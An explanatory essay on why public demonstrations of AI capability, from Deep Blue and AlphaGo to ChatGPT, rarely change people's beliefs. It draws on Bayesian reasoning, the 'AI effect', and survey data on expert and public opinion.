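# Why public demonstrations of AI capability rarely change minds

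## What is a demonstration of AI capability supposed to prove?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do things that would take intelligence if people did them. Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, defined it in roughly those words in 1968. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) connects this view with the field's long habit of testing machines one task at a time. The habit suits public display, because researchers can choose a task that clever people are proud of and have a machine do it in public. A *capability demonstration* is a public event or published result meant to show what an AI system can do, usually against a human standard. Researchers have staged such demonstrations for decades, and for much of that time people who work on AI have complained that audiences leave with their opinions unchanged.

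Demonstrations commonly take one of three forms. In a match, the system plays a human champion at chess, Go or a video game, and spectators need little expertise to understand the result. In an exam, which researchers call a benchmark, it answers a fixed list of questions whose answers the examiners already know. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI put together Humanity's Last Exam because language models (programs that learn to write and answer questions from huge amounts of text) were already scoring above 90% on popular older benchmarks, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In the third form, the system tries to solve an open problem, which is a question that no person has managed to answer, usually in mathematics. Mathematicians or a proof-checking program must then confirm that its answer is right.

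### One chess match, three claims

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a spectator could have drawn at least three conclusions, which need very different amounts of evidence.

The *event claim* is that a particular system got a particular result on one occasion, under specific conditions. In a chess match, these include the program, the champion it played, the number of games and the time allowed for thinking. The moves are on record, and most people readily accept the event claim after a well-run match, though a doubter could still allege that a grandmaster secretly chose some of the moves.

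The *capability claim* is that the program is reliably that good at chess. On one philosophical account of capability, given in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A single match is only one sample of that reliability. *Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2025) argues that evaluators present scores as direct measurements of ability, although the scores are inferences and each inference rests on a theory of what ability is.

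The simplest such theory is classical test theory, which comes from the psychological testing of people. It models an observed score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the person's true score and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to her ability. She may be tired one day and lucky the next, but over enough equivalent tests her average score approaches θ.

Jo and Wilson object that AI systems break this assumption because their scores shift systematically with the wording of a question, the software settings and the surrounding context. They therefore add a term for each: φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε. Repeating the test under the same conditions does not average these extra terms away. In chess, a program might win six games and still have a serious weakness that none of them exposed. Something similar happened in the video game Dota 2. Chollet recounts that the program OpenAI Five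 beat top human players, but that once other players could try it, those who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. The capability claim was therefore false in its natural reading, even though the event claim was true.

A loss also needs careful interpretation, because a program that loses a match may still be as strong as the champion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* separates competence, or having an ability, from performance, or showing it successfully, and someone can have an ability but fail to show it.

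The *broad claim* is the larger view that people think the demonstration bears on, for example that machines can think or that general AI is near. Chess once seemed a natural test of such claims. Chollet quotes the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, who wrote in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation, reasoning from ends to means and several kinds of learning. Many people at the time thought chess involved nearly all of rational thought. If they were right, a machine that played like a champion would have been a thinking machine, or nearly one.

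People still argue for broad claims about AI, now with better evidence. In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Their argument does not rest on any single feat. Erika Johnson, reporting for the University of California, describes a ladder of increasingly demanding evidence, from basic literacy and adequate conversation, through gold-medal olympiad performance and doctoral-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

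Whether a demonstration changed someone's mind depends on which of the three claims is meant. A chess fan who thought before the match that no computer could beat the champion, and who admits afterwards that one can, has changed her mind a great deal. If she also thought that computers do not think, and still does, someone who asked her only about thinking would conclude that the match had not changed her mind. In The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine*, a self-described critic readily calls the feats of computers amazing and credits them to human progress, but still insists that no computer is thinking. More demonstrations of the same kind will probably not change his view, because he already accepts what they most directly establish.

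### Belief as a matter of degree

Bayesian philosophers and statisticians treat belief as a matter of degree, whereas the phrase "changing one's mind" makes it sound all-or-nothing. They represent a reasonable person's confidence in a claim as a probability. Her *prior* is the probability she gives the claim before she sees the evidence, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. How much the evidence should change her confidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

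The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule, in a form equivalent to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer gives a 20% probability to the broad claim that machines are close to reasoning in general. She thinks a chess program has a 60% chance of winning a match if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so a win has a likelihood ratio of 3. When the program wins, her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%.

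Only the ratio between the two chances matters here. *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, describes a medical test that catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 30% of the healthy. A positive result on it is exactly as strong evidence of illness as a positive result on a test with rates of 60% and 20%. Because the program's win raised the observer's confidence in the claim, a loss would have had to lower it. She gave a loss a 40% chance if the claim was true and an 80% chance if it was false, so a loss would have lowered her confidence from 20% to about 11%.

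Her belief has more than doubled, a large change for one chess match, but she still thinks the broad claim is more likely false than true. A pollster who asked her for a yes or no before and after the match would record "no" both times. This alone could explain some of the apparent stubbornness of audiences, though estimating how much requires the surveys and experiments.

A second observer also starts at 20%, but he thinks a fast enough computer can win at chess by searching through moves, whether or not machines are anywhere near general reasoning. He therefore gives the program a 60% chance of winning in either case. His likelihood ratio is 1, so he stays at 20% whether the program wins or loses. Both observers started with the same opinion, watched the same match and calculated correctly, but they disagree about what a chess match is evidence of.

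Disagreement about likelihoods should be rare in a well-designed experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often design experiments so that everyone can know the likelihoods, and that any remaining dispute comes down to people's priors. For example, a doctor can look up how often a screening test catches a disease and how often it raises a false alarm. Chess has no known false-alarm rate as a test for general intelligence, because nobody has ever had a set of machines, some generally intelligent and some not, to try it on. The likelihood ratio of a capability demonstration is therefore a matter of opinion, at least for a claim as broad as general intelligence, and two people can disagree about it for years without either making a mistake that the other could point out.

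### The AI effect and the moving goalposts

People in the field have long explained audiences like the second observer less charitably. In *Machines Who Think*, her history of early AI, Pamela McCorduck remarked that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers or solve simple informal problems, "a chorus of critics" replied that this was not thinking. *The AI effect today* (Krašovec, 2025) starts from that passage. The other stock quotation, from the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, appears in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002): "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical." By then the pattern was known as the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it.

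Writers use the term "AI effect" for two slightly different things. The first is a change in what people call "AI". Prospect's example is handwriting recognition, which people stopped calling AI once it became a useful product, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) likewise describes tasks dropping off the list of AI problems when someone solves them without full-fledged intelligence. A person can change the label without any view on whether machines think. The second is denying that the machine thought, as McCorduck's critics did, and this is the version that bears on broad claims.

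Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds the idea, though not yet the name, in a 1948 report by Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may see intelligence in a machine while another, who has worked out the rules of its behaviour, feels little temptation to. This is close to Brooks's remark about magic, and it suggests that people can stop being impressed without being dishonest, because a trick no longer looks clever once they understand how it works. It would also make experts the hardest people to impress. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason why Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test, in which a machine has to pass for a human being in conversation.

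*Moving the goalposts* is a harsher charge because it is partly about motive. It means changing the standard of proof after seeing the result in order to protect an opinion. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how a friend of the writer makes this charge with a thought experiment. If you took today's AI systems back to 1995, the friend argues, most people there would call their intelligence humanlike, perhaps superhuman. This is a good way to find out whether a standard has moved, but it leaves open whether the 1995 standard was a good one. People then had never met a machine that could converse fluently and could only guess what else such a machine could do.

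The standard for success can also become easier to meet. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) gives the example of machine translation. Early researchers, working largely with intelligence agencies in mind, measured a system by how far it fell short of 100% accuracy, because a bad translation could set off a political crisis. The later systems that people hailed as successes did a significantly different job, which was valuable but less demanding.

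A charge of moving the goalposts holds only if the same person held the earlier standard, which is harder to show than it looks. Krašovec writes that denials of machine intelligence always come after the machine has succeeded and never before, but Gonçalves's history contains a counterexample. Turing was at first content with chess as a testing ground for machine intelligence. In 1949, 48 years before Deep Blue won, critics such as Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi objected that chess was bound by rules, and they wanted mastery of human language instead. Anyone who repeated their view in 1997 was not moving the goalposts. McCorduck's chorus was made up of many people, and if enthusiasts set up chess as the test while others dismissed the win, no individual need have changed position.

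### Evasion or correction

Still, some people must have believed in the chess test and then dropped it. Chollet, who quotes McCorduck's remark, thinks they were right to drop it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it very well must have learned it, using a general ability to learn that could have been applied to many other things. That makes chess a fair sign of intelligence in a person. This reasoning fails for a program, because engineers can supply the skill directly, through built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data, and the program can win by shortcuts that have nothing to do with how people think. Chollet attributes the intelligence to the engineers who wrote the program. Researchers' hopes for chess did come to little. They used to argue that serious progress at the game would yield insights and techniques for real-world problems, a forecast that *Measuring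 Intelligence through Games* (2011) dismisses with the words "well, no".

These people had assumed that a machine could hardly win without general reasoning, which made a win strong evidence of such reasoning. When they saw how a machine actually won, they learned that the chance of winning without it was high. The likelihood ratio therefore fell towards 1, and the test lost its value as evidence. This was ordinary learning that could hardly have happened before the match, so a change of standard after the result does not by itself show that anyone was being evasive.

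Brooks has criticized people both for underrating AI and for overrating it. He regretted that problems stop being magical once they are solved, but his *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) warns that people who hear of a machine doing one task assume it can do everything a person with that ability could do. His examples were the narrow systems of the time, including the programs that won at chess and Go. The warning has less force for a system that converses, wins olympiad medals and solves research-level problems, since observers then have less to guess about.

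Krašovec argues that people deny machine intelligence to avoid a conflict in their beliefs. They experience their own intelligence as self-awareness, he says, so granting that a machine is intelligent pushes them towards granting that it is aware, which they are sure it is not. Intelligence then becomes whatever AI cannot yet do, and no demonstration could count in AI's favour. His evidence is a reading of what critics wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. This can establish that such denials exist, but not that people make them for the reason he gives. Both he and Chollet accuse their opponents of being too human-centred, Krašovec because they treat human intelligence as the only kind, and Chollet because they assume that a machine acquires a skill the way a person does.

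Two rough checks help show whether someone who rejects a test after a machine passes it is correcting a mistake or evading the evidence. The first is whether they apply the same standard to failures. Someone who decides that a win at chess is no evidence that machines think must also stop citing the years when machines lost at chess as evidence that they could not. The second is whether they publish a replacement test before anyone knows how machines will do on it. Chollet, for example, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and practice, and released a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to do so. A critic who dismisses each success without ever naming a result that would count fails this second check.

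## Do demonstrations really leave beliefs unchanged?

Most of the evidence that audiences ignore demonstrations consists of quotations from published critics of AI, who are a poor sample of any audience. A better test is to ask people what they believe before and after a demonstration. Researchers have rarely done this for a particular event, but several groups have tracked opinion about AI over periods when its abilities changed a great deal. Their results do not support the simple claim that beliefs stay the same. People quickly gave up mistaken claims about what AI could do. Their broad claims about AI also changed, but more slowly, and it is usually hard to say what caused the change.

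### The students who backed Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against the Korean grandmaster Lee Sedol and won four. Before the match, Bae, Cha and colleagues (2017, *Social networks and inference about unknown events*) asked undergraduates at Seoul National University to predict the result on a six-step scale, from AlphaGo winning every game to Lee winning every game. About four in five expected Lee to win most or all of the games.

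The researchers then followed 63 students through the match, collecting a forecast for each game after the previous one ended. Most students first backed Lee. Of the 43 whose first-game accuracy Bae and colleagues report, only about ten picked AlphaGo. Lee lost that game, and most students leaned towards AlphaGo from then on.

A month later the researchers asked the students to compare the two players on a five-step scale. Of the 37 students in this part of the analysis, none still rated Lee the better player. About 80% rated AlphaGo slightly or highly superior, and the rest rated the two equal. The students had almost completely changed their minds about AlphaGo's ability. This was reasonable because Lee had a long public record and AlphaGo had hardly any, so the students could learn a lot from even one game.

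These numbers should be read with care, however. The 37 students came from one university, and they do not include 20 of the original 63 for whom the researchers lacked other data. Nineteen of those 20 had expected Lee to win most or all of the games, so the follow-up misses many of his firmest supporters. The students also answered different questions, forecasting a result before the match and comparing the two players' abilities afterwards. There was no control group. Koreans spent that month arguing about AI, and the students on average watched only about one game on television, so news coverage and conversations may have influenced them as much as the play did. Bae and colleagues asked only about Go, so a student who decided that AlphaGo was the stronger player may not have changed her mind about whether machines can reason.

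The study was mainly about friendship, but its results hint at why some opinions last longer than others. When forecasting the first game, only 12% of students whose friends mostly knew one another departed from their initial view, compared with 38% of students with more scattered friends. Those percentages represent roughly two of 17 students and ten of 26, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (the paper's p-value of 0.0056 looks like a slip for 0.056). The categories are also a problem, because a student who expected Lee to win narrowly, by three games to two, was counted as having a low opinion of his chances. If she then picked him to win the first game, the researchers recorded a departure from her belief.

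### The "AlphaGo shock"

A study of how Koreans talked about the match bears more directly on broad claims about AI. *Us vs. Them* (2017) reports interviews with 22 people, who described AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human being and dreaded that it would come to threaten their existence. At least for these people, the match had a bearing on what machines might become, not only on how well a program plays Go.

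The public mood was similar. One Korean headline read "The 'Horrifying Evolution' of Artificial Intelligence", according to the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, and a newspaper's Go correspondent described a gloomy night when many people drank. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a public shock that quickly set off a national discussion. President Park Geun-hye soon announced that the country would invest roughly $860 million in AI by 2020. She called Korea lucky, because "we have learned the importance of AI before it is too late" (quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*).

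Government spending on that scale in response to a board game suggests that the match changed opinion, but Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, gives a reason not to read the reaction as a simple change of belief. The World Economic Forum had put forward a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" just before the match, and Korean commentators soon linked it to the "Alphago Shock". Maeng argues that both phrases were so vague that people could use them to mean different things, and that this misunderstanding helped to expand and sustain the discussion of AI. On this reading, the match was partly an occasion for plans that some people already favoured. None of these sources compares measured opinion before and after the match, so they do not show how many Koreans changed their view of AI, or for how long.

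AlphaGo surprised AI researchers too. Conn (2016) writes in *AlphaGo and AI Fears* that a few months earlier, most of them would have said a program that strong was probably a decade away. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, told her he saw nothing radically new in its design. Experts had expected Go to require a new technique for breaking the board into parts, as people do, but combining known methods with more computing power was enough. Russell concluded that the techniques "may be more powerful than we thought." Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher, went further and said that general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed.

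Chollet saw little sign of general intelligence in the way machines win at chess, whereas Krakovna looked at how AlphaGo had won and became somewhat more confident that general AI was near. The two views are compatible, because a program without general intelligence can still be evidence that fewer steps remain than people thought. Asking whether the match changed someone's view of general AI therefore combines two questions, whether the program has general intelligence and how close general AI is. Surveys of researchers have mainly covered the second.

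### When researchers expect human-level AI

The longest-running series comes from the research group AI Impacts. Its surveys ask AI researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the median researcher gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2061, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In the 2022 survey the median date was 2060, and in the 2023 survey it was 2047, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports. (*Futures with Digital Minds* gives 2050 for 2022, but it also reports a 13-year shift, which only fits 2060.)

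The predicted date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though OpenAI Five beat top players at Dota 2 in those years. The median wait fell from 45 years to 38, but only because time had passed. Then it fell from 38 years to 24 in fourteen months. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT during that period, in November 2022, but the release may not account for the whole change.

But the two surveys questioned different people. AI Impacts drew its 2022 respondents from two publication venues and its 2023 respondents from six, and participation grew from about 700 to 2,778. If researchers at the four added venues already expected human-level AI sooner, the median would have fallen even if no one had changed their mind. The answers also depend heavily on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers about "full automation of labor" instead, meaning that machines could do any occupation better and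 more cheaply than people. Although the two questions sound almost alike, AI Impacts has consistently found that people who get the automation question give much later dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Replying to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025), Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that the results of a 2024 survey should be out soon.

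Public forecasts moved in the same direction. *Futures with Digital Minds* also reports that on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the announcement of the first general AI system was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025. The site's membership changes over time too, so this series has the same weakness.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem by questioning the same people again. Its panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. In mid-2025 the institute asked them how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. It repeated the question in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the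 superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Of all participants, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one point and 11% fell by more than one point.

These figures may partly reflect stubbornness, but the answers were already high, and one point on this scale is the distance between credit cards and electricity, so someone's opinion can change a lot without moving more than a point. The institute also recorded which level each person thought most likely. The share of experts who chose the level of electricity, a "technology of the century", rose from 38% to 53% in nine months. Whether the panel barely moved or moved noticeably therefore depends on how coarse a measure the reader picks.

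Two of the best-known changes of mind in the field came in 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's AI systems, said they had been wrong about how far off human-level AI was. Hinton left Google in May and told The New York Times that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or even longer, but no longer did. The performance of the new chatbots had impressed him, and he also had a theoretical reason to think digital networks may learn better than brains, since many copies of one network can pool what each has learned. Bengio shortened his estimate from decades to between five and twenty years.

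These cases show that a few years of progress can overturn the broad views of people who understand the technology very well. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people hear about eminent researchers who change their minds and seldom about those who don't. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, had seen the same systems but still put the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero at the end of 2023 (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

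### Being impressed without approving

Opinion polls mostly ask people whether they welcome AI, not what they think it can do. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,500 in the summer of 2023, using the same questionnaire. Respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions, such as granting a loan, diagnosing an illness or releasing a prisoner. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 24% to 30%, and the share saying that only a human should decide rose from 18% to 26%. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it.

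So opinion moved against AI. ChatGPT may still have impressed people, since someone can become more confident that a machine is capable and for that reason want it kept away from prisoners and patients. Baumann and colleagues did not ask about capability, and with separate samples and no comparison country they cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change.

American surveys give some evidence that beliefs do change. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) compares national samples that were asked the same questions in late 2021 and spring 2023. The second sample saw more of a mind in AI systems, felt more threatened by them, expected sentient AI (AI that can have good and bad experiences) to arrive sooner, and was more opposed to building it. In 2023 one in five adults believed that some AI was already sentient, and 63% supported a ban on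 AI smarter than humans. The claim that a machine has a mind is very broad, and many people were moving towards accepting it, which critics accuse the public of refusing to do. They may have moved too far, since fluent speech is weak evidence of feelings.

*Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) offers the most detailed series. Since April 2024, Jones has paid eleven Americans a day to say how much they agree with the sentence "I support further development of artificial intelligence". His published data run to the end of May 2026, with 8,551 respondents. On a scale from −3 to +3, average support was 0.99 in the first 30 days and 0.46 in the last 30. Support rose slightly until about April 2025 and then fell at nearly one point a year. Jones's earlier weekly series, which ended in April 2022, had an average equivalent to about 0.48 on the same scale. The wording was different, so the levels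 are not strictly comparable, but it would be rash to describe the whole period as a continuous decline in support.

When Jones invited respondents to explain their answers, their reasons often had little to do with feats of intelligence. Some had lost work to AI. The odds of mentioning water or electricity rose more than sixfold per year. Republicans' support overtook Democrats' in December 2024, just after the Republican party won the presidency and both houses of Congress. A mathematician's proof or a champion's defeat is only one possible influence on support, alongside electricity bills and party loyalty, and nothing in the survey series links the turning point in support to a demonstration.

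### An hour of argument at Harvard

A survey from March 2026 did measure the same people's views on a very broad claim before and after a single event, although the event was a talk rather than a demonstration. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In an anonymous survey before and after the event, attendees estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded.

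*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median answer rose from 50% to 70%, which is a single step on the answer scale. Respondents chose among seven ranges, each reported as its midpoint, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 chose the same range twice, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The 54 could include people whose estimates changed within a range, for example from 42% to 58%.

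How much people moved depended on how much they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Same range | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

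One other person had heard nothing about the subject. A Bayesian would expect roughly this pattern, since someone who has already heard an argument should have taken it into account, and hearing it again should move her little. People who knew the subject may also just have had firmer opinions, and we cannot tell from the survey which explanation is right. In any case, the drop among experts comes from two people.

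People who knew the subject well arrived with about the same estimates as the newcomers, which counts against a lasting effect. If hearing such arguments permanently raised people's estimates, the well-informed should have started higher. Perhaps the effect wears off, or perhaps the newcomers who chose to attend were already unusually worried. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience only on the night of the talk, so nobody knows what the newcomers' estimates were a month later.

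This result and the AlphaGo case don't establish that talks change minds and demonstrations do not. The audience members chose to attend a lecture based on a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Only about half of the 180 people present completed both surveys. Those who did had just spent an hour with a speaker who wanted them to raise their estimates, which creates some pressure to do so even in an anonymous poll. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper.

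The event also differed from a match or an exam. The audience at a match has to decide for itself what the result implies about general AI, whereas a speaker explains the implication and defends it. In terms of Bayes' rule, he presents evidence and also argues for a likelihood ratio. The second chess observer described earlier, who thought a computer could win by searching through moves, would have stayed at 20% however many matches he watched, but an hour with someone who disputed that assumption might have changed his estimate.

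### Spectacle, use or argument

The closest thing to an experiment on a demonstration is *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took questions from the BBC's debate programme *Question Time* and had ChatGPT answer them in the style of the people who had answered them on the programme. A representative sample of 948 British people, who did not know where the answers came from, rated the imitations as more authentic, coherent and relevant than the real answers. The researchers asked the participants for their opinions about AI in public debates, told them that ChatGPT had written the imitations, and then asked whether this affected their point of view. Over 90% stood by their opinions.

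This result is striking because the participants had just been fooled themselves, but it may not show the stubbornness described in the complaint. The questions were about whether AI can contribute something valuable to public debate, how openly people should disclose its use, and whether it needs regulation. A voter can prefer a machine's answer to a politician's and still think that a debate without humans is worthless, as some participants wrote. Others did change their views: they admitted that they knew less about AI than they had thought, became friendlier to its use in debates, and wanted more regulation. A few excused the humans because they had not had time to prepare their answers carefully. That is a fair point about the comparison, but someone who wanted to discount the result would also make it.

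The evidence that personal use changed opinion is stronger, but still circumstantial. Researchers' timelines did not change during six years of public feats, then shortened once anyone could try a chatbot. But ChatGPT could also write, explain and converse on almost any subject, which is better evidence of general ability than AlphaGo's skill at one board game. People may have changed their minds because they used ChatGPT or because it was stronger evidence of what AI could do, and the surveys cannot separate the two. The Swiss poll cannot either, because it counted people who had tried ChatGPT but had no earlier answers from them.

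Argument alone did little in the one experiment here that had a control group. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, such as "AGI [artificial general intelligence] is too far away to be worth worrying about", then gave each a randomly chosen short reading. Three of the four readings warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. When the experts rated the statements again, they were slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the emotional scenario did no better than the news article. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Field suspects that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs. The experts' comments suggest they may instead have read the argument and found it weak. One objected that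 you cannot extrapolate from a graph, because trends do not predict the future.

Many of Field's experts were newcomers to this subject, and 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as self-preservation. So although the Harvard table fits the idea that argument moves newcomers and not experts, that idea does not easily reconcile Field's result with the Harvard one. Five minutes of reading may be too little, or a live exchange may persuade in a way that text does not.

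None of these researchers randomly assigned people to watch a demonstration, use a system or hear an argument and then asked them all the same questions. Only the Seoul team went back to its participants weeks after a particular event, and it asked only about the capability claim. Jones's daily series could show whether support for AI jumps after a famous result, but with eleven respondents a day it could detect only a large or lasting jump.

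Nobody even asked participants in advance how likely they thought each outcome was if their broad claim was true, and how likely if it was false. Without those estimates, the survey data can't show whether an unmoved participant thought the result equally likely either way, and so was right by her own estimates to keep her view, or saw strong evidence and ignored it.

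## How were wins, losses and near-ties in games explained?

No one surveys the spectators after a match between a machine and a champion, but players, engineers and commentators explain the result in their own words. Since 1997 they have used the same few explanations, and AI enthusiasts use them as readily as sceptics do. Whether an explanation justified keeping an opinion depends on what the person believed beforehand, but we can still identify what each explanation denied and, in a few cases, check whether later events supported it.

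### Deep Blue beats Kasparov

Most people who followed chess expected Kasparov to beat Deep Blue in their May 1997 rematch. He had beaten an earlier version by four points to two in February 1996, and most experts predicted that he would take at least four of the six points this time, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last, so Deep Blue won by 3½ points to 2½.

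EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* recounts that after losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov hinted that a hidden human had picked the machine's most damaging moves and accused IBM of creating a hostile environment that spoiled his thinking. In the second game, Deep Blue had passed up a chance to win material and played quiet positional moves of a kind he thought no computer would choose. Yet after beating Deep Blue in 1996, he had said that he sensed the beginnings of artificial intelligence in it, something he had never felt from a machine before.

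The logs of Deep Blue's calculations might have eased Kasparov's suspicion, but IBM refused to hand them over during the match. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the computer scientist Drew McDermott defended the refusal, arguing that giving Kasparov the logs would have been like bugging the hotel room where he discussed strategy with his seconds. Kasparov wanted another match, which would have tested the capability claim much better than six games could. IBM retired the machine instead, so neither doubters nor believers could test their views any further. According to EBSCO, the company knew it could not improve its position.

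Other chess players blamed Kasparov. The result stunned the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who had commentated on the match. In his half of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he wrote that Kasparov had prepared poorly and had not understood Deep Blue's weaknesses, but also that a human defeat was inevitable, whether in 1997 or 2007. If he was right on both points, the match was weak evidence of Kasparov's strength relative to the machine that year, and the date of the defeat hardly mattered.

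### Was it only brute force?

The explanation that lasted longest was that Deep Blue won by "brute force". It could examine about 200 million positions a second, scoring the ones it reached and choosing the move that led to the best outcome, and many commentators concluded that its win had nothing to do with intelligence. IBM encouraged this view. On its match website, it predicted great things from such systems but said they would not come about "because of any artificial intelligence", as quoted in *Deep Blue and human intelligence*. Murray Campbell, one of the machine's builders, said there was "no psychology at work" in it, according to *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*.

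Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and a founder of AI research, and his co-author Toshinori Munakata thought IBM was giving Deep Blue too little credit. In their half of the 1997 commentary, they wrote that Deep Blue had on average four or five moves to consider at each turn, even after discarding lines not worth pursuing. Looking one move further ahead therefore multiplies the work by four or five, so doubling a computer's speed lets it look at most half a move further ahead (log 2 ÷ log 4 = 0.5). Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since 1996, yet Kasparov and the watching grandmasters noticed a qualitative change in its play. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge, such as a large library of openings and the ability to value a bishop differently in different kinds of position.

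Simon had a stake in the argument because he had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report in the Spokesman-Review from the week after the 1996 match, gives his explanation for why he was wrong. He had expected programs to win by searching selectively, as people do, and had not foreseen how well they could play by brute force. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking. The philosopher John Searle replied "Baloney" and compared Deep Blue with his pocket calculator.

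McDermott agreed with the sceptics that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow it could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. He rejected their usual complaint, that it searched "blindly". He argued that this would rule out every possible intelligence, because any real explanation of intelligence must build it out of parts that are not intelligent. Even if a grandmaster's skill came mostly from comparing the board with 10,000 positions he had studied, we would call it insight because he is unaware of the comparing, but we would call the same process mechanical in a computer because we could see every step. McDermott also admitted that in 1996 he had told his students it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans.

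McDermott ended by writing that saying Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess is like saying an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, had used the same comparison in the 1996 report to support the opposite conclusion, that a machine can get round deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping. They hardly disagreed about what Deep Blue did, but McDermott used "thinking" to mean what the machine achieved, while Hofstadter used it to mean a particular way of achieving it.

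### How Hofstadter changed his mind, twice

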